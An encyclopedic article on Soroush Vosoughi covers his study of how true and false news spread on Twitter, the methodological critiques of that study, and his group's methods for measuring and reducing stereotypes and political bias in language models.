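# Soroush Vosoughi on false news and socially aligned language models

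## Who Soroush Vosoughi is and what he has said about AI

Soroush Vosoughi is an associate professor of computer science at Dartmouth College, where he leads the Minds, Machines, and Society research group. Outside his field, he is known mostly as first author of a 2018 study in *Science*, which found that false news spread farther and faster than true news on Twitter. He has since turned to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He and his students have published methods for reducing political bias in what these models write, for editing text that violates stated values, and for training a model on conversations in a simulated society.

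### From rumors to language models

Vosoughi earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at MIT. For his doctorate, which he finished in 2015, he developed algorithms to detect rumors on social media and verify them automatically, according to Bio Summit's *soroush vosoughi*, a biography from his postdoctoral years. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher in the MIT Media Lab's Laboratory for Social Machines. There he was technical director of Electome, which received Knight Foundation funding, and led graduate students who wrote algorithms for analyzing election-related content, according to MIT Media Lab's *Soroush Vosoughi* profile. He also held a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society.

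By early 2020 he was at Dartmouth. According to his Dartmouth faculty entry, *Soroush Vosoughi*, his underlying interest is computational models of cognition, which he approaches through language. That is broader than misinformation or chatbots, and his group's papers also cover other fields, including medicine and finance.

A 2022 project on propaganda falls about halfway between his two main subjects. Vosoughi and a co-author, Prashanth Vijayaraghavan, built a language model that flags propaganda on Twitter and names the technique, such as whataboutism or a strawman argument. To get labeled examples, they searched for replies in which one user accuses another of using a particular technique, rather than paying people to label tweets. Dartmouth's *As AI Talks, People Are Beginning to Listen* (2022) gives the example of a tweet about a poll in which 47% of respondents believed a candidate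 had cheated, and a reply calling this the bandwagon fallacy. The approach saves labor, extends easily to other languages, and avoids the biases of hired labelers. It presumably introduces a different bias, since people are quicker to spot propaganda from the other side.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program trained to predict text, which can therefore write it. In the most common design, the program receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure compares this with the word that really came next and adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly, so that the real word becomes more probable. After enough repetitions the program can continue almost any passage: it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and goes on from there. (Some older models, such as Google's BERT, instead learn to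 fill in missing words from the text on both sides.)

This procedure does not separate true sentences from false ones, or decent ones from vile ones. If a slur often follows a certain phrase, predicting the slur counts as correct. Vosoughi told Dartmouth's news office in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, that the models reflect their training data, "biases, toxicity, and all".

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can use the same method as the original training. Researchers at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Xi'an Jiaotong University trained two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, further on partisan news and social media posts. MIT Technology Review's *AI language models are rife with different political biases* (2023) reported that left-leaning models moved further left and right-leaning ones further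 right.

Choosing good examples is slow, and for many requests people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Hence the reward model, a second model that scores outputs in place of a human judge during training. Annotators first compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The reward model then learns to assign scores that fit those choices. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

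$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weakness of this method is that it optimizes for the score, so if the annotators had odd tastes, or the reward model learned only a crude version of their tastes, the language model will end up with the same defects.

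Vosoughi and his co-authors use the term social alignment for making a model behave in line with established social values. RLHF is one way to do this, and the group has tried others. With any method, it is hard to decide which values count as established because, as Dartmouth noted in its December 2022 article, values differ between regions and cultures and change over time. Vosoughi responded in the article that moral philosophy offers some well-known values to draw on, such as choosing the greatest good for the greatest number. But philosophers have argued against that principle for two centuries, so a developer who builds it into a model is taking a side in that dispute.

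### Stereotypes, persuasion and neglected languages

As part of the group's recent work on bias, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023), with Vosoughi as senior author, looked for the parts of language models that carry stereotypes in *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*. They concentrated on attention heads, small units that determine, for each word, which other words in the passage affect how the model processes it. The smaller models in the study have around a hundred attention heads, and the researchers asked whether a few of them cause most of the stereotyping.

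To find out, the researchers froze each model and attached a small classifier to label sentences as stereotypical or not. They then switched the heads on one at a time, in random order, and recorded how much each one changed the classifier's accuracy. They repeated this in many random orders because two heads may do the same job, and then whichever is switched on first gets the credit. The average change for a head is its Shapley value, a measure that game theorists devised for dividing credit among players who work together.

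They used test sentences from three existing collections and one they made with ChatGPT. The new collection has 416 implicitly stereotypical sentences and 374 neutral ones about 17 demographic groups. In one example, the speaker tells a Muslim who wants to be a chemist that this is "an interesting choice", which becomes "a fascinating career path" in the neutral version. Human checkers looked at 100 pairs of stereotypical sentences and their neutral rewrites. A majority agreed that the stereotype was present in 95 of the pairs and that the rewrite had removed it in 86.

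Across six models, 15% to 30% of the attention heads accounted for most of the performance. Ma and colleagues call this "a small subset" in their abstract and "a substantial portion" in their introduction. The rankings of heads correlated only weakly between collections of sentences (0.10 to 0.42). The researchers attribute this to heads with overlapping functions, and they found some support for that explanation when removing the top heads from one collection's ranking also hurt accuracy on the others.

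So far this concerns recognizing stereotypes, which is not the same as producing them. The next experiment joined the two. The researchers deleted the heads that mattered most for recognition and measured how often the model still rated a stereotypical sentence as more likely than its alternative. A stereotype score of 50% means no overall preference. Because a broken model would also score 50%, they combined this with a language score, which measures whether the model still favors sensible sentences over senseless ones:

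$$\text{combined score} = \text{language score} \times \frac{\min(s,\ 100 - s)}{50}$$

where *s* is the stereotype score. A model with a language score of 80 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 64. With no stereotype preference it would get the full 80.

Pruning raised the combined score in all six models. The best case was T5-base, where deleting 62 heads added 3.09 points and brought the stereotype score to within 0.11 of 50, with no loss of language ability. However, the stereotype score is an average, so a model could reach 50 by favoring stereotypes about one group and reversing them for another.

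Ma and colleagues also wrote that pruning does not harm performance on other tasks, which slightly overstates their results. They ran the pruned versions of BERT and RoBERTa on eight standard language test sets, and each did worse than its original on seven. Most of the losses were under three points, but RoBERTa fell from 72.56 to 67.15 on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suggest that such tasks have too little training data to make up for the missing heads.

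Dartmouth's article *Zeroing In On the Origins of Bias in Large Language Models* reports 60 models for this study, but the paper has six. The article also explains that pruning requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider cannot apply it to ChatGPT. Vosoughi added that users can change the set of sentences to remove some stereotypes and leave other associations alone: "it's not a one size fits all." A diagnostic model may need to account for a disease being more common in older women, while a model that sorts job applications should not use age or sex at all.

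Persuasion is a newer interest. In *Communication is All You Need*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several language models converse to produce persuasive dialogue with minimal human oversight. They judged the results natural, varied and strategically persuasive, even on socially taboo subjects. Researchers who study manipulation need such dialogue, and real examples are hard to collect. It could presumably also help someone train a more persuasive chatbot. The method resembles the group's simulated society, where conversations among models also supply the training data.

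Dartmouth's *Publications* page for the group lists two other papers from 2025. ImpScore is a learned measure of how implicit a piece of language is, and follows naturally from the chemist example. *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models* uses a term from memory research for people's better recall of the first and last items on a list. Several more papers, most of them with the researcher Ivory Yang, deal with endangered languages, including Navajo and Nüshu. The group evidently still works on misinformation, where Vosoughi began. In July 2026 Dartmouth announced what it called the first AI tool to flag misinformation in a Bantu language, by the undergraduate Fabrice Niyigaba, and pictured Niyigaba with Vosoughi and Yang.

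### Public statements

Most of Vosoughi's recorded remarks on AI date from the months after ChatGPT appeared, when reporters and colleagues wanted someone to explain it. He told Dartmouth (2023) that February that the technology had existed for some time and that OpenAI had added an easy interface for the general public. He also credited the company with a way of refining the model through human feedback, to steer it away from offensive language and unethical exchanges. He said teachers should update the curriculum and the rules to account for students using ChatGPT for coursework, because "We cannot put the genie back in the bottle". He was then working on tools to detect ChatGPT's writing.

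He was blunter at a campus panel on language learning on March 3, 2023, where he said that many of ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, according to Dartmouth's *How Does ChatGPT Influence Language Learning?* (2023). "The model is not magic," he said. "It cannot create knowledge out of thin air." He said it reflected what was on the web, which was full of misinformation and toxic speech. He was talking to language teachers about whether to trust the grammar lessons of ChatGPT as it stood in early 2023.

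At the same panel he worried about the power of the few corporations that could afford to build large models, because people who came to rely on the models would be relying on those corporations for their knowledge. His nightmare was a price rise from three hundredths of a cent per query to $15, a 50,000-fold increase, rather than a complete loss of access.

In August 2023 two news stories brought him into the argument over political bias. MIT Technology Review asked him about the study from Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Xi'an Jiaotong, whose authors had put 62 political statements to 14 models and found quite different leanings. For Vosoughi the big question was whether cleaning the training data of bias is enough, "and the answer is no." It is very hard to scrub a huge collection of text completely, he said, and models readily bring out even low levels of bias. He also cautioned that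 a model which makes things up may give answers that do not reflect its "internal state". (The other outside researcher in the story, Ruibo Liu of DeepMind, was Vosoughi's own doctoral student, so readers were getting one research group's view twice.)

The study showed that adding partisan text shifts a model, which does not quite prove Vosoughi's claim that removing such text leaves bias behind. Better evidence came in December 2024, when MIT researchers trained reward models only on "truthful" data sets, which were supposed to be objective. The models still showed a left-leaning bias, and it was stronger in larger models, according to MIT News' *Some language reward models exhibit political bias*. Truthful data is not the same as politically balanced data, but the result goes in the direction Vosoughi predicted.

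The other story was in the *Washington Post*, about research that found a liberal lean in ChatGPT. "It's very unlikely that the web is going to be perfectly neutral," Vosoughi told the paper, in a comment that Dartmouth's *Research shows ChatGPT leans toward liberalism* (2023) reprinted. He added that a larger data set makes the bias show more clearly in the model. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* soon criticized both the research and the *Post*'s coverage. It cited Colin Fraser's finding that ChatGPT's answers agreed with the Republicans most of the time when the questions about the average Democrat and the average Republican swapped places. The critique does not undermine Vosoughi's remark about the web, which does not depend on that research. His claim about size is harder to assess, since a data set's contents matter as well as its size. The 14-model study speculated that older BERT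 models were more conservative because they had learned from books.

In *Exploring Language Use Through the Lens of AI*, a September 2025 interview for Dartmouth's admissions magazine, Vosoughi used "antisocial tendencies" to cover a model's tendency to stereotype, be biased or use hate speech. He said his group tries to measure, understand and, "importantly", mitigate these tendencies. He also said he builds AI systems into his course assignments to free students for more interesting and creative thinking.

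Much of the other material that carries his name publicizes the group's work rather than stating his views. Dartmouth's *The Minds, Machines, and Society Group* page lists an October 2023 feature in *Nature* on teaching robots a moral code and a July 2023 article in *Communications of the ACM* on the misuse of chatbots. It also lists his talks, including one on "Prosocial Language Models" that he gave at several universities in 2022 and 2023, and one on generative AI that he gave to the New Hampshire House committee on science, technology and energy on September 26, 2023. The list gives dates and titles but no transcripts.

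In the remarks quoted above, Vosoughi took no position on catastrophic risk from AI, on pausing its development or on how governments should regulate it. He came closest when he worried about dependence on a few companies, but he proposed no policy to address it. His views on these questions can't be inferred from research on stereotypes and bias, because people who do that research disagree widely about the larger dangers.

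## How true and false news spread on Twitter

Vosoughi was a doctoral student at MIT when two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. During the lockdown he followed the news on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, where users also spread rumors of a third bomb and a third suspect. He called this a "wakeup call" in Digital Trends' *Fake news spreads faster than truth, but bots aren't to blame*. He asked his adviser, Deb Roy, whether he could change his thesis topic to the spread of misinformation online, according to The Outline.

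### Rumor Gauge

The thesis led to a system that predicts whether a rumor is true before any trusted source has confirmed or debunked it. In *Rumor Gauge*, Vosoughi, Mohsenvand and Roy (2017) tested it on 209 rumors with at least 1,000 tweets each. Some concerned the Boston bombings, the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, or that year's Ebola epidemic, and the rest came from fact-checking sites.

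The researchers tried 37 signals and kept the 17 that had a statistically significant link to whether the rumor was true. Four concern language, such as the share of tweets that contain a negation. Six concern the users, such as whether Twitter had verified their accounts, and seven concern how the rumor travels. The best single signal, which gave 68% accuracy on its own, was how often someone with many followers retweets someone with fewer. Well-known people may be choosier because they have more to lose from passing on a stranger's false claim.

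To combine the 17 signals, the researchers fitted one statistical model to how the signals changed over time in true rumors and another to how they changed in false ones. They classified a new rumor as true if its history was more probable under the first model. They trained the system on 208 rumors, predicted whether the remaining one was true, and repeated this for all 209. The system was right 75% of the time, compared with 54% for calling every rumor false.

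The system's 75% accuracy was measured just before a trusted source confirmed or denied the rumor. It barely beat chance during the first half of a rumor's life, which was roughly the first day, since the average rumor lasted 51 hours. The researchers also seem to have chosen the 17 signals using all 209 rumors, including those later held out for testing, which would inflate the result somewhat.

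### How the 2018 study collected its data

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, took up a more general question: do false claims travel differently from true ones? Twitter helped fund the study and opened its full archive to the researchers. (Roy had been the company's chief media scientist from 2013 to 2017.)

Vosoughi and his coauthors counted any claim made on Twitter as news, whoever made it. They avoided the term "fake news" because politicians had come to use it for unfavorable coverage. They used "rumor" for a claim as it spreads from person to person, and "cascade" for an unbroken chain of retweets that starts from one original tweet. If ten people tweet the same claim independently and nobody retweets them, the rumor has ten cascades with one user each.

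The researchers determined which claims were true from the verdicts of six fact-checking sites, including Snopes, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, which they put on a common scale. When two sites had covered the same rumor, they agreed 95% to 98% of the time. All the disagreements were about whether a rumor was "mixed" or mostly true or false, and no site called a rumor true that another called false.

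The researchers then found the rumors on Twitter by working backwards from replies, because people often answer a dubious tweet with a link to a fact-check. They collected about 500,000 English-language tweets with links to the six sites, picked out the direct replies, and traced each one to the tweet it answered. Software compared that tweet with the headline of the fact-check, dropped poor matches and left doubtful ones for a person to inspect. The researchers then searched the archive for other original tweets with the same photo, link or text, and gathered all the retweets.

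After removing accounts that looked automated, Vosoughi and his colleagues had 82,605 false cascades, 24,409 true ones and 19,287 mixed ones, involving about 3 million people. These cascades came from 2,448 rumors (1,699 false, 490 true and 259 mixed). The paper's abstract calls the 126,000 cascades "stories", as did much of the press coverage, although there were about fifty times fewer separate claims. Smithsonian Magazine called all 126,000 "fake news" stories, but about one in five was true.

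### Size, depth and structural virality

Suppose one person posts a tweet and four others retweet it. If all four retweet the original directly, the cascade is a small broadcast. If each person instead retweets the one before, it is a chain. The study's four measures of a cascade come out as follows:

| Measure | Broadcast | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Size (number of users) | 5 | 5 |
| Depth (retweet steps from the first tweet to the most distant one) | 1 | 4 |
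| Maximum breadth (most users at any one depth) | 4 | 1 |
| Structural virality | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of users. With $n$ users, and $d_{ij}$ for the number of steps between users $i$ and $j$, it is

$$v = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij}$$

Five users make ten pairs. In the broadcast, four pairs are one step apart and six are two steps apart, so the average distance is 1.6 steps. In the chain, the distances add up to 20, so the average is 2. The gap widens as cascades grow, because the average for a pure broadcast always stays below 2, while the average for a chain keeps rising with its length.

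### What the study found

False cascades were larger, deeper, broader and more viral in structure than true ones. From the study's totals, a false cascade had about 43 users on average and a true one about 8. The largest false cascade had 46,895 users and the largest true one 1,649. With suspected bots excluded, about 61% of false cascades and 75% of true ones had no retweets.

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that the truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. False political news traveled deepest and reached the most people. The spreaders' popularity could not explain the results, since users who spread false news had fewer followers, were less active and had joined Twitter more recently.

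The most quoted figure is that people were 70% more likely to retweet falsehoods than the truth. It comes from a logistic regression, a model of the chance of a retweet, which controlled for the account's age, activity, follower counts and verified status. The coefficient for falsehood was 0.535. Since $e^{0.535} \approx 1.71$, falsehood multiplied the *odds* of a retweet (the chance of a retweet divided by the chance of no retweet) by 1.71. If people retweet a true claim 1% of the time, they would retweet a false one 1.7% of the time, which is 70% more. If they retweet a true claim half the time, the rate for a false one would be only 63%. "70% more likely" is therefore accurate only if retweets are rare. The comparison group included mixed rumors as well as true ones.

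Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that people prefer to share falsehoods because falsehoods are more novel. To test this, they sampled tweets that 4,769 users could have seen in the 60 days before retweeting a rumor. They then used a topic model, which describes a text as a mixture of subjects (200 of them here), to measure how much the rumor differed from those tweets. False rumors differed more than true ones on all three distance measures.

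The researchers also checked whether people reacted as if the rumors were new to them. They counted the words in replies that a standard dictionary links to eight emotions. Replies to false rumors had more words linked to surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones had more linked to sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The gap was largest for surprise, at 0.205 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was half that for disgust and below 0.07 for the other four.

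This fits the novelty explanation but falls far short of proving it, and the researchers did not claim that novelty causes retweets. Everyone in the novelty sample had retweeted a rumor, so the comparison leaves out people who saw something equally novel and did not retweet it.

### Bots and human nature

The researchers concluded that humans were responsible for false news spreading more than true news, although many people in 2018 blamed automated accounts for the spread of false news. They ran every account through a detector that scores how bot-like it is from 0 to 1, and removed the 13.2% of accounts that scored 0.5 or above. When they put the bots back, cascades of true and false news grew by similar proportions, and false news still spread more.

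They also tried lower cutoffs and wrote that "all our findings still hold". The findings keep their direction but get weaker. With a cutoff of 0.3, the gap in average depth between false and true cascades (on a logarithmic scale) falls from 0.057 to 0.016. The smaller gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. This cutoff removes 54% of accounts, surely including many humans, so the drop doesn't show that bots caused the original gap. Similar numbers of bots can also differ in how active they are. In *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, the proportion of users with automated software was about the same for every kind of news outlet, but the automated accounts that spread fake news were much more active than the others.

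Vosoughi drew a broad conclusion from the bot result. He told The Outline that he did not blame Twitter or other platforms but "something that has always existed in human nature", a liking for gossip and rumors that is "now amplified". The study can't really separate human nature from the platform, because all its data came from Twitter. Removing bots shows what people did there, but they might have behaved differently on a site that worked another way.

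Vosoughi favored teaching people to spot false news. He also told Digital Trends that platforms could show a quality score beside a story, like the calorie count on a menu, and said, "I don’t think they should censor anyone". In the World Economic Forum's *False news travels faster than true stories on Twitter* (2018), he said that if some people spread false news on purpose and others unwittingly, the problem has two parts and may need several tactics.

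### Did the fact-checkers pick unusual rumors?

Fact-checkers do not choose rumors at random, and this alone could make false claims look more popular than they are. They may investigate a false claim because it has gone viral, and a true one merely because it sounds odd. MIT Sloan's 2018 press release, *False news spreads widely and easily*, described the sample as "contested news stories", which is more accurate than "news".

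Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated the problem and built a second sample of rumors that none of the six sites had checked. They ran the rumor detector from Vosoughi's earlier work on about 3 million English-language tweets from June to December 2016 until it had flagged 300 candidates. Three students, who did not know about one another, discarded candidates that were not rumors or that a fact-checking site had covered, then researched the remaining 169 rumors on the web. All three agreed on 90% of the verdicts.

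These rumors had 13,240 cascades, and again the false ones were larger, deeper and more viral. The largest false cascade had 1,565 users and the largest true one 128. This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not create the result. However, the sample covers half a year around a US presidential election, and the detector can only find rumors that have already attracted some attention. Neither sample includes much of the true news that nobody disputes, such as football scores and train delays. The study therefore compares the spread of false news with that of true claims that were in doubt, not with that of true news as a whole.

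These results differ from those of a 2014 study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook, in which Friggeri and colleagues found that true and false rumors spread to about the same depth and that true ones got more shares per rumor. Vosoughi and colleagues replied in a note that the Facebook sample was smaller, that it missed the rise of false news after 2013, and that more shares need not mean deeper or faster spread. The objection about sample size is odd because their own study had only 2,448 rumors, though they may have been counting cascades. The point about shares is sound, but the two studies still conflict on a similar measure. Dividing the Twitter study's totals by the number of rumors gives about 2,070 users per false rumor and 410 per true one. The platform or the period may account for the difference.

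Later work on other events mostly agrees with the Twitter result. *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) reports that false rumors about the pandemic were, on average, more viral than true ones. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), on Chilean Twitter during the 2019 protests and the pandemic, also found that false content reached more people, and that it grew as large in two hours as true content did in six. But the Chilean cascades consist of replies, so a false claim that drew many corrections would appear to have spread widely. Vosoughi and colleagues left replies out because a reply may be an objection.

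### Large cascades and deep cascades

The 2018 paper's summary is that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly". These four findings overlap because a cascade can't grow large without also growing broad, deep or both, as Johan Ugander pointed out in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested how much of the difference in shape between true and false cascades comes from size. They drew subsamples from the 2018 data in which the true and false cascades had identical sizes, and the differences in depth, breadth and structural virality almost vanished. Stanford News (2021) explained that if one true and one false story had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell which was which from the pattern of retweets. The method can detect differences where they exist,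 since cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed in shape when Juul and Ugander matched them by size.

A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone who shares a story stays active for a while, during which others may retweet it from them, and then drops out. Suppose also that there are always plenty of new people to reach. Each new event is a retweet with probability $p$ or a dropout with probability $1-p$, and a more infectious story has a higher $p$. A finished cascade of five users always takes four retweets and five dropouts, so any particular sequence of events has a probability proportional to

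$$p^4(1-p)^5$$

This factor is the same for broadcasts and chains. Whether a cascade is a broadcast or a chain depends on the order of the events and on which active user each event involves, and $p$ affects neither. Raising $p$ makes large cascades more common but does not change the proportion of chains among cascades of exactly five users.

Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are. They did not dispute that false cascades are larger, since they compared true and false cascades of the same size to study their other features. In the slides for his talk *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul accepts that false news "gets bigger" and recommends making it less infectious. A platform that attached warnings to long retweet chains would flag popular stories, whether true or false.

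The sixfold gap in how quickly true and false cascades reached 1,500 users may have a similar explanation. The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, so any true cascade that reached 1,500 was nearly finished, and cascades usually slow down towards the end. A false cascade on its way to 40,000 users passes 1,500 while it is still growing fast. This could account for at least part of the gap, which is also based on very few true cascades.

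Cascade size may not explain every difference between true and false rumors. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) analyzes individual retweets rather than whole cascades, and still finds differences after controlling for cascade size. False rumors attracted relatively more retweets further down the chain. That finding depends on knowing each person's position in the chain, which is hard to determine.

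*Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that fake news had higher structural virality than real news on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The paper's overall test does not appear to match cascades by size, so Juul and Ugander's objection may apply to it too.

### Who retweeted whom?

Twitter's data show who wrote the original tweet and who retweeted it, but not whose retweet each person saw. So the broadcast and the chain in the five-user example look identical in the raw data, with four retweets all credited to the first author.

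Vosoughi and colleagues used lists of followers to reconstruct the path each tweet took. Suppose Alice wrote a tweet, and Bob retweeted it before Carol did. If Carol followed Bob but not Alice, they assumed that she got it from Bob. If she followed both, they credited Alice. Twitter did not supply dated follower lists, so they had to estimate who was following whom at the time.

DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) object in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* that this rule assumes people retweet only accounts they follow, although they can also find tweets through search or recommendations. Twitter made its algorithmic feed the default only in 2016, near the end of the period studied. The researchers rebuilt more than 40,000 of the 2018 study's cascades with a method that picks the source of each retweet at random but favors accounts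 with many followers and accounts that shared the story recently. They made 100 versions of each cascade under each of nine settings of these preferences.

For cascades of more than about 100 users, the new versions had little in common with the 2018 ones, with a similarity below 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical links. The random versions also differed a good deal from one another. DeVerna and colleagues then compared all ten methods (the original and the nine settings) in pairs, on depth, maximum breadth and structural virality. Of the 135 comparisons, 122 showed a statistically significant difference.

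This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to quote an exact depth. But with tens of thousands of cascades, even slight differences can be significant, and the test can't show which method is closest because nobody knows the true paths. *Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter*, a study of the Irish abortion referendum, used the same kind of rule as the 2018 study and called the rule's past performance "very reasonable".

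The 135 comparisons also compare methods with each other, not true news with false. A method that exaggerates depth equally for both kinds of news would preserve the difference between them. But the errors may not be equal, because false cascades are larger, and larger cascades offer more possible sources for each retweet. Juul and Ugander's matching reduces this imbalance, but it also removes most of the difference in shape. The difference in size does not depend on the reconstruction, because counting the people who retweeted a story doesn't require guessing where they found it.

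## Correcting political bias and harmful text in language models

In the Twitter study, Vosoughi only observed what people shared. At Dartmouth, he began trying to change the text that language models produce. He and his doctoral student Ruibo Liu developed one method that corrects political bias while a model generates text and another that edits a bad answer afterwards.

### Measuring bias in GPT-2

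In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. When the researchers gave it "I'm from Massachusetts. I will vote", it continued with Hillary Clinton.

They varied the gender, location and topic in such prompts. They used 17 male and 17 female first names, the 50 US states sorted into four groups by the result of the 2016 election, and keywords in seven topic groups, such as healthcare and immigration. A classifier then scored each continuation from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

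*Indirect bias* is the effect of an attribute when the prompt mentions no political side:

$$B_{\text{indirect}}(o, A) = \Delta(X_o, X_A)$$

Here $X_o$ is the set of texts for one option, such as red states, and $X_A$ is the set for all options of that attribute. $\Delta$ is the second-order sliced Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of scores, which is roughly how far the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. If the two distributions had the same shape but one sat 0.3 higher, the distance would be 0.3. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the distance can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports values up to 4.27. The researchers presumably rescaled them, so the figures are useful for comparing models but have no obvious absolute meaning.

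*Direct bias* uses prompts that do name a side, such as "I am a democrat" or "I am a republican". It is the difference between the indirect bias under liberal prompts (L) and under conservative ones (C):

$$B_{\text{direct}} = \left|B^{L}_{\text{indirect}} - B^{C}_{\text{indirect}}\right|$$

The idea is that a fair model should write equally well for either side. GPT-2 sometimes failed at this. In one sample, it continued a prompt about Amy, a Republican, by having her vote for Clinton.

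Both measures compare groups of texts, so they miss a slant that all the groups share. A model that wrote identical left-wing text about every state would score zero on both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that indirect bias has no direction. The measures can also penalize a model for accurate knowledge. Massachusetts votes Democratic, and a model that has learned this will get a worse score for location than one that hasn't.

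### Rewarding neutral words

The researchers left GPT-2's training data and architecture alone and adjusted its internal state as it wrote. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state $s_t$, the next token (a word or part of one) is the action $a_t$, and the model's probabilities for that token are its policy $\pi$. The reward for a token $x_t$ is

$$R(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\theta_d}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, D(x_t)\right]$$

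where $\theta$ stands for the original model, $\theta_d$ for the adjusted one, and $D$ for a score of how neutral the token is. The fraction is there because the sample text comes from the original model. If the adjusted model makes a neutral token twice as probable as before, that token counts double.

Rewarding neutrality alone could produce gibberish, so the method maximizes

$$\lambda R - \text{KL}(\theta \,\|\, \theta_d)$$

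The KL term measures how far the adjusted probabilities have drifted from the original ones, much like the drift penalty in RLHF. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The program halves $\lambda$ when the drift reaches twice a chosen target and doubles it when the drift falls to half the target.

The neutrality score $D$ can come from two sources. The first is word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words so that related words lie close together. The researchers extracted 250 typically liberal and 250 typically conservative words from news articles. If $d_L$ and $d_C$ are a token's total distances from the two lists, the score is

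$$D = d_L^2 + d_C^2 - |d_L - d_C|$$

The squared distances push the model away from both lists, and the last term is supposed to penalize words that are closer to one list than to the other. In the formula as printed, however, the squares can outweigh the penalty. A word at distances of 5 and 5 scores 50, while a word at distances of 8 and 2 scores 62, so the formula favors the word that is closer to one list.

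The second source is a classifier trained to distinguish liberal text from conservative text. The reward is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely side. This is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. The method combines this reward over the last few tokens, giving the most recent the most weight. A classifier can detect a slanted phrase made of ordinary words, which a word list would miss.

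### Bias before and after

Both versions reduced both kinds of bias, and the classifier did better overall:

| Attribute | Measure | Original GPT-2 | Word embeddings | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Indirect | 1.02 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Gender | Direct | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Location | Indirect | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Location | Direct | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Topic | Indirect | 1.94 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
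| Topic | Direct | 1.95 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

(The 1.95 looks like a mistake, since the seven topic groups behind it average 1.39.) Immigration had by far the highest indirect bias of any topic, at 4.27, and the classifier version reduced it to 0.33. But the immigration group has only three keywords: "border wall", "immigration ban" and "sanctuary cities". The word-embedding version made indirect bias worse on electoral and social topics.

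Simpler methods had little effect. Replacing political words with their nearest synonyms lowered average indirect bias from 1.31 to 1.30, and choosing substitutes more carefully lowered it to 1.17. The classifier version lowered it to 0.34.

Debiasing raised perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, from 28.7 to 62.5 with the classifier and to 63.7 with word embeddings. Liu and colleagues treat higher perplexity as lower fluency, and write that it does not grow drastically even at the strongest setting. That is true only in comparison with the weakest setting, which for gender had already raised perplexity from 28 to 53 while cutting indirect bias by just 0.06.

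However, the models that measured perplexity had been trained on the original GPT-2's output, so they would rate any departure from it as less predictable, even a well-written one. The researchers also asked 170 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the texts from 1 to 7. Readability rose from 4.33 to 4.93 with the classifier. The texts may therefore have been less predictable without being harder to read.

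The same raters noticed much less change in bias. They rated the original texts 4.72 for bias and the texts produced with the classifier 4.25, although the automatic measure of indirect bias had fallen by 74%. One likely reason is that the classifier supplying the reward and the classifier judging the results were trained on the same collection of news articles, so the method was partly learning to score well with the judging classifier.

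AAAI, which runs the conference, lists the work's prize as "AAAI-21 Outstanding Paper Award: Special Track on AI for Social Impact". Dartmouth calls it a "Best Paper Award", a name AIhub used for that year's top prizes in *Congratulations to the #AAAI2021 best paper winners* (2021). The same six authors published an extended version, *Quantifying and Alleviating Political Bias in Language Models*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022.

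### Is the midpoint neutral?

This method defines "liberal" and "conservative" using ten American news outlets, including CNN, NPR, Fox News and Breitbart. Liu and colleagues took each outlet's ideology from a Pew Research Center survey of news consumption and applied it to all of that outlet's articles, whatever their subject.

The judging classifier was about 98% accurate on articles it had not seen, but those articles came from the same ten outlets as its training articles. It may have learned to recognize a talk-radio transcript or a newspaper's house style as well as political content. The researchers removed the outlets' names to make the sources harder to recognize. Even so, the classifier may be less accurate on GPT-2 text, such as a passage that begins "My wife knows a lot about abortion", than on news articles.

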